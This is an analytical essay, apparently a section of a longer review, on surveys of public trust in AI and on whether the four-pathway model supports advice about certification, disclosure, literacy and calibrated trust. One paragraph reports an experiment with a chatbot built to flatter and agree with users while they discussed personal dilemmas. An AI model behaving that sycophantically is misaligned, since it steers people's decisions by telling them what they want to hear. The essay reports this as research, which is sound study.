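The other consistent predictor, feeling that technology brings you closer to others, is not in the four-pathway model. People who felt this way trusted AI more in every country, and in Ireland, Poland and South Africa the link was stronger than the one for positive attitudes. Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest that a sense of belonging with other users creates a feeling of safety. They did not ask about safeguards, so their study can't show whether the institutional pathway would still have been the strongest predictor.

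Their predictors explain between 28% and 50% of the variance in trust, compared with the team's 79%. They measured trust with a single question, which leaves more random error, but their predictors are also less similar to trust itself. A model predicts better when its drivers resemble its outcome, so the 79% doesn't prove that the team has found the more important causes.

All these studies measure what people say about trust, which can differ from how they behave. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural experiment in which people said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after receiving either. In the 2025 survey, trust and use of AI correlate at .48, so they share less than a quarter of their variance. Even if safeguards were proven to increase stated trust, that would not show how much more people would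 rely on AI.

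## What does the model tell organisations to do, and is the advice well supported?

Most of the team's advice is sensible, but little of it follows from the model, which links trust to what people believe and includes no actions that a firm could take. The team based its recommendations partly on what respondents said they wanted and partly on its own judgement. Other researchers have since run experiments on certificates and disclosure, and in several of them the recommended step raised trust only slightly, if at all, or reduced it.

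### Where the advice comes from

The 2023 report gives organisations advice under each pathway.

| Pathway | Advice | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Accept external oversight | The model, and respondents' wish for regulation |
| Institutional | Partner with universities | Respondents' confidence in universities, and judgement |
| Motivational | Start from a clear benefit to people | The model |
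| Motivational | Design with users, avoid "benefit selling" | Judgement |
| Uncertainty reduction | Protect data, keep humans in control, adopt assurance mechanisms | What respondents said would raise their trust |
| Knowledge | Support AI literacy | The model, weakly |
| Knowledge | Disclose AI use, adapt to different groups | Judgement, and differences between groups in the survey |

A single firm has the least influence over the strongest pathway, the institutional one. A bank, for example, can't pass laws or repair the reputation of every other bank, but it can accept outside oversight and look for a partner that people trust more. In the 2025 survey, 78% of people in advanced economies had at least moderate confidence in universities and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public's interest, compared with 60% for commercial organisations. Gillespie and colleagues conclude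 that companies could benefit from working with universities.

But respondents rated universities, not companies with a university partner. The public's confidence might extend to the company, or the partnership might damage the university's reputation. *Conditional Values* (2026) notes that much of the research on AI governance implies that trust in institutions carries over to AI. It also cites Molina and Sundar's work on content moderation, in which distrust of humans sometimes made people trust AI more.

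The model supports the advice to start from a clear benefit, because expected benefits are its second strongest driver. It does not support the warning against "benefit selling". The team measured the benefits people expect, and both advertising and a good product can raise those expectations. Taken alone, the coefficient would be a reason to talk up the benefits. The warning is good advice because disappointed users may stop trusting the system, but the team had to add that reasoning to what the model shows.

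The most concrete advice falls under uncertainty reduction, which has one of the two weakest links to trust. This advice rests mainly on what people say they want. In 2025, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurance mechanisms. The most popular mechanism was the right to opt out of having one's data used (86%), and 84% chose the ability for humans to override the system. In addition, 88% of employees wanted humans to have at least half the say in managerial decisions. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), many Australians also wanted a doctor to review AI-written summaries before patients saw them.

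The published model has no variable for assurance mechanisms, so it can't estimate their effect on trust. The survey trends don't show whether these mechanisms raise trust either. On comparable questions in the 17 countries surveyed twice, the share of people who said such mechanisms would raise their trust grew from 72% to 80% between 2022 and 2024, while trust fell. People may be asking for more checks because they trust AI less.

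The survey only partly supports the advice to adapt to different groups, because age and education matter little once people's beliefs are taken into account. A firm would probably learn more by asking its users what they expect and fear than by sorting them by age.

### Do certificates raise trust?

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested whether certificates and similar checks change trust and behaviour. They asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank, and randomly gave them one of four advisers:

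- an automated adviser with no further information,
- an automated adviser that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased,
- an automated adviser with a mathematical proof that it would take their investment preferences into account,
- a certified human adviser.

The researchers expected trust to rise with each level of assurance from the first adviser to the third, but it hardly changed. The assurance affected only how well people felt they understood the adviser. The median investment was higher with the mathematically verified adviser (€65,000, against €50,000), but this difference in the sample was not a reliable effect. Participants' trust changed substantially after they learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed.

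Both the money and the certifying agency were imaginary, so a familiar seal might work better in real life. Tausch and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of them on AI certification, that found labels had no effect on trust, and research on online shops that found seals increased it. One proposed explanation is that a label helps only when trust is below a certain level. If so, a certificate would increase trust in an unknown start-up more than in an established bank.

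The same review cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers said professional certification was very important when choosing a financial adviser. The experiment used different people, but the contrast is a reason not to treat the 83% in the 2025 survey as a forecast.

Certification could also be useful even if customers don't notice it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that a company can scale back its internal checks without outsiders knowing, and that independent certification would make its conduct visible and comparable, as it does in food safety and finance. A hospital could refuse to buy uncertified systems, for instance, which would benefit even patients who had never heard of the certificate. This argument is about making AI more trustworthy, and the paper doesn't test whether the public would respond to certification.

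### KPMG's interest in assurance

KPMG helped to fund the surveys and sells the kind of check they recommend. In May 2026 it launched Trusted AI Assurance in Singapore (KPMG, 2026). EDB's *Trusted AI Assurance*, a page from Singapore's economic development agency, says KPMG developed the service to address a "trust deficit" in the business community and boost adoption of AI. In the United States, KPMG offers AI Assurance and KPMG AI Trust, and its services include formal reports on whether a client's AI meets a given standard (CPA Practice Advisor, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*).

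The surveys also appear in the marketing of these services. When KPMG AI Trust launched in 2025, SecurityBrief cited the finding that only 46% of people were willing to trust AI. On its web page for the 2023 study, KPMG promotes its risk and regulatory services below the results.

Gillespie and colleagues say the university team conducted the 2025 research independently. They took advice from a group that included at least five KPMG staff, but say they controlled how the research was conducted and reported. One result supports this claim, because assurance by an independent third party, the service KPMG sells, was the least popular mechanism on their list, at 74%. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), however, reports interviews in which people preferred third-party labels to labels that companies award themselves.

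KPMG profits if companies believe that buying assurance will win the public's trust. This financial interest makes independent experiments more important, though it doesn't mean the survey data are wrong.

### Does disclosing AI use raise trust?

The 2023 report advises organisations to tell people when they use AI. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less as a result. The result held across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and changing the wording didn't prevent this. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a feeling that work done with AI is less legitimate.

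They measured trust in the person who used AI, not in the AI system, so the results don't directly contradict the four-pathway model. But a firm that follows the advice will care about both. If a consultant tells clients that AI helped write a report, they may trust the consultant less even if they trust the software.

Disclosing AI use does not always lower trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites similar losses in news, but both gains and losses in advertising. In the news experiment reported in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a detailed account of how journalists had used AI lowered readers' trust, while a single line did not. Yet readers said they preferred the detailed version, or a short one they could expand, which is another case of people asking for something that did not raise their trust.

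Disclosure can also help when readers already suspect that AI was involved. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study in which readers of research abstracts speculated about who had written an abstract if it carried no disclosure. Disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstract seem more trustworthy.

Avoiding later exposure is a stronger reason to disclose AI use than the hope of gaining trust. In an article published by the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann report that people lose even more trust when others expose their use of AI later than when they disclose it themselves. Anyone likely to be found out may therefore lose less trust by disclosing. The European Union's AI Act also makes some disclosures compulsory.

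Labels can change what people think of an AI system without changing how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter and agree with them. Warnings about this tendency lowered trust by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations but had little effect on how closely people followed the chatbot's advice. A label that only said the system was AI made no detectable difference.

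### What the 2025 report tells employers

The 2025 report gives organisational leaders a longer list of actions. It recommends that they invest in AI literacy, make someone accountable for AI, build responsible practices into everyday work and monitor how AI affects employees. It also recommends making it safe for employees to be open about using AI, since 57% of those who use it at work had hidden the fact or presented AI output as their own. The experiments on disclosure suggest that employees may hide their use because admitting it can lose them their colleagues' trust. Making openness safe is therefore a plausible remedy, although the survey doesn't test it.

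The team had better evidence for these recommendations than the four-pathway model. The team estimated two other models with data from employees in organisations that use AI. One predicts how often employees use AI, and the other predicts critical engagement, such as checking AI output and considering its limitations.

| Driver | Frequency of use (B) | Critical engagement (B) |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | .46 | .41 |
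| AI strategy, culture and support for literacy | .23 | not listed |
| Performance benefits | .09 | .21 |
| Responsible AI governance | −.09 | .11 |
| Trust in AI at work | .05 | −.24 |
| Negative impacts | −.05 | .06 |

Trust hardly predicts how often employees use AI once the other drivers are held fixed, and higher trust predicts less checking. An employee whose trust is one standard deviation higher than another's would need AI literacy about .6 standard deviations higher (.24 ÷ .41) for the model to predict the same level of critical engagement.

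AI literacy is the strongest driver in both models, but the knowledge pathway is weak in the model of public trust. The best argument for teaching people about AI is therefore that they may use it more carefully, whether or not they trust it more. These results, like the earlier coefficients, are based on self-reports.

The results on training are less encouraging. Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). The latter difference remained after the team accounted for how often people used AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trained employees may trust AI too much, or feel entitled to make their own rules. Training may also make people better at recognising their own lapses. A course that teaches only how to get more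 out of the tools could plausibly make the problem worse.

Policies weren't associated with better behaviour either. Breaches such as uploading company data to public tools were most common where employers had banned generative AI (67%), followed by workplaces with a policy to guide its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). The team concludes that bans may not work and that employees need clear guidance and education.

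The figures can't show that policies cause misuse, because employers may write policies when staff are already misusing AI, and an employee can't break a policy that doesn't exist. They don't show that guidance reduces misuse either. The better evidence for governance is its small positive link to critical engagement (.11).

### Is more trust the right aim?

Trust in AI is useful only if it matches what a system can reliably do. Researchers call such trust "calibrated trust". People who trust an unreliable system are worse off than those who don't.

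Many employees seem to fall short of it. In the 2025 survey, 66% of those who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it (42% at least sometimes and 24% only rarely), and 56% had made mistakes because of AI. Not every case is a failure of judgement, since some output is too trivial to need checking, but the survey didn't ask what was at stake. Still, an employer who tries only to raise trust could easily end up with more unchecked work.

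The model predicts more trust wherever people believe they are protected, but that belief can also differ from the actual safeguards. In the 2023 study, people in the BICS countries were more likely than others to consider the safeguards adequate, although their countries ranked low on governance. In the 2025 data, people in India and China rated their safeguards almost equally (5.3 and 5.2 out of 7), although India was still debating AI legislation and China already had a broad set of rules. In Finland, where the AI Act had recently entered into force, the average was 3.3.

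Gillespie and colleagues recognise this problem. They write that the lower trust in advanced economies can be seen as "appropriate rational caution" rather than a deficit, given the state of regulation and people's limited knowledge of AI. They also tell leaders that high trust is not an end in itself and that employees should learn to match their trust to the system and the task. *Conditional Values* cites a similar argument by Busuioc and Maggetti, who reject maximum trust as a goal for governments and favour trust based on accountability and proven reliability.

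This reply is convincing, but it goes beyond the model. The surveys measure how much people trust AI, not whether the AI deserves it, so they can't be used to tell which respondents are too cautious and which are too trusting. Calling people in advanced economies rational for being cautious is a judgement about the systems and laws in those countries.

Organisations can also choose among the recommendations by how well each one supports calibrated trust. A hospital that publishes its diagnostic system's error rate gives patients a reason to trust a good system and avoid a bad one. A general promise of responsible AI can reassure patients equally whether the system is good or bad.
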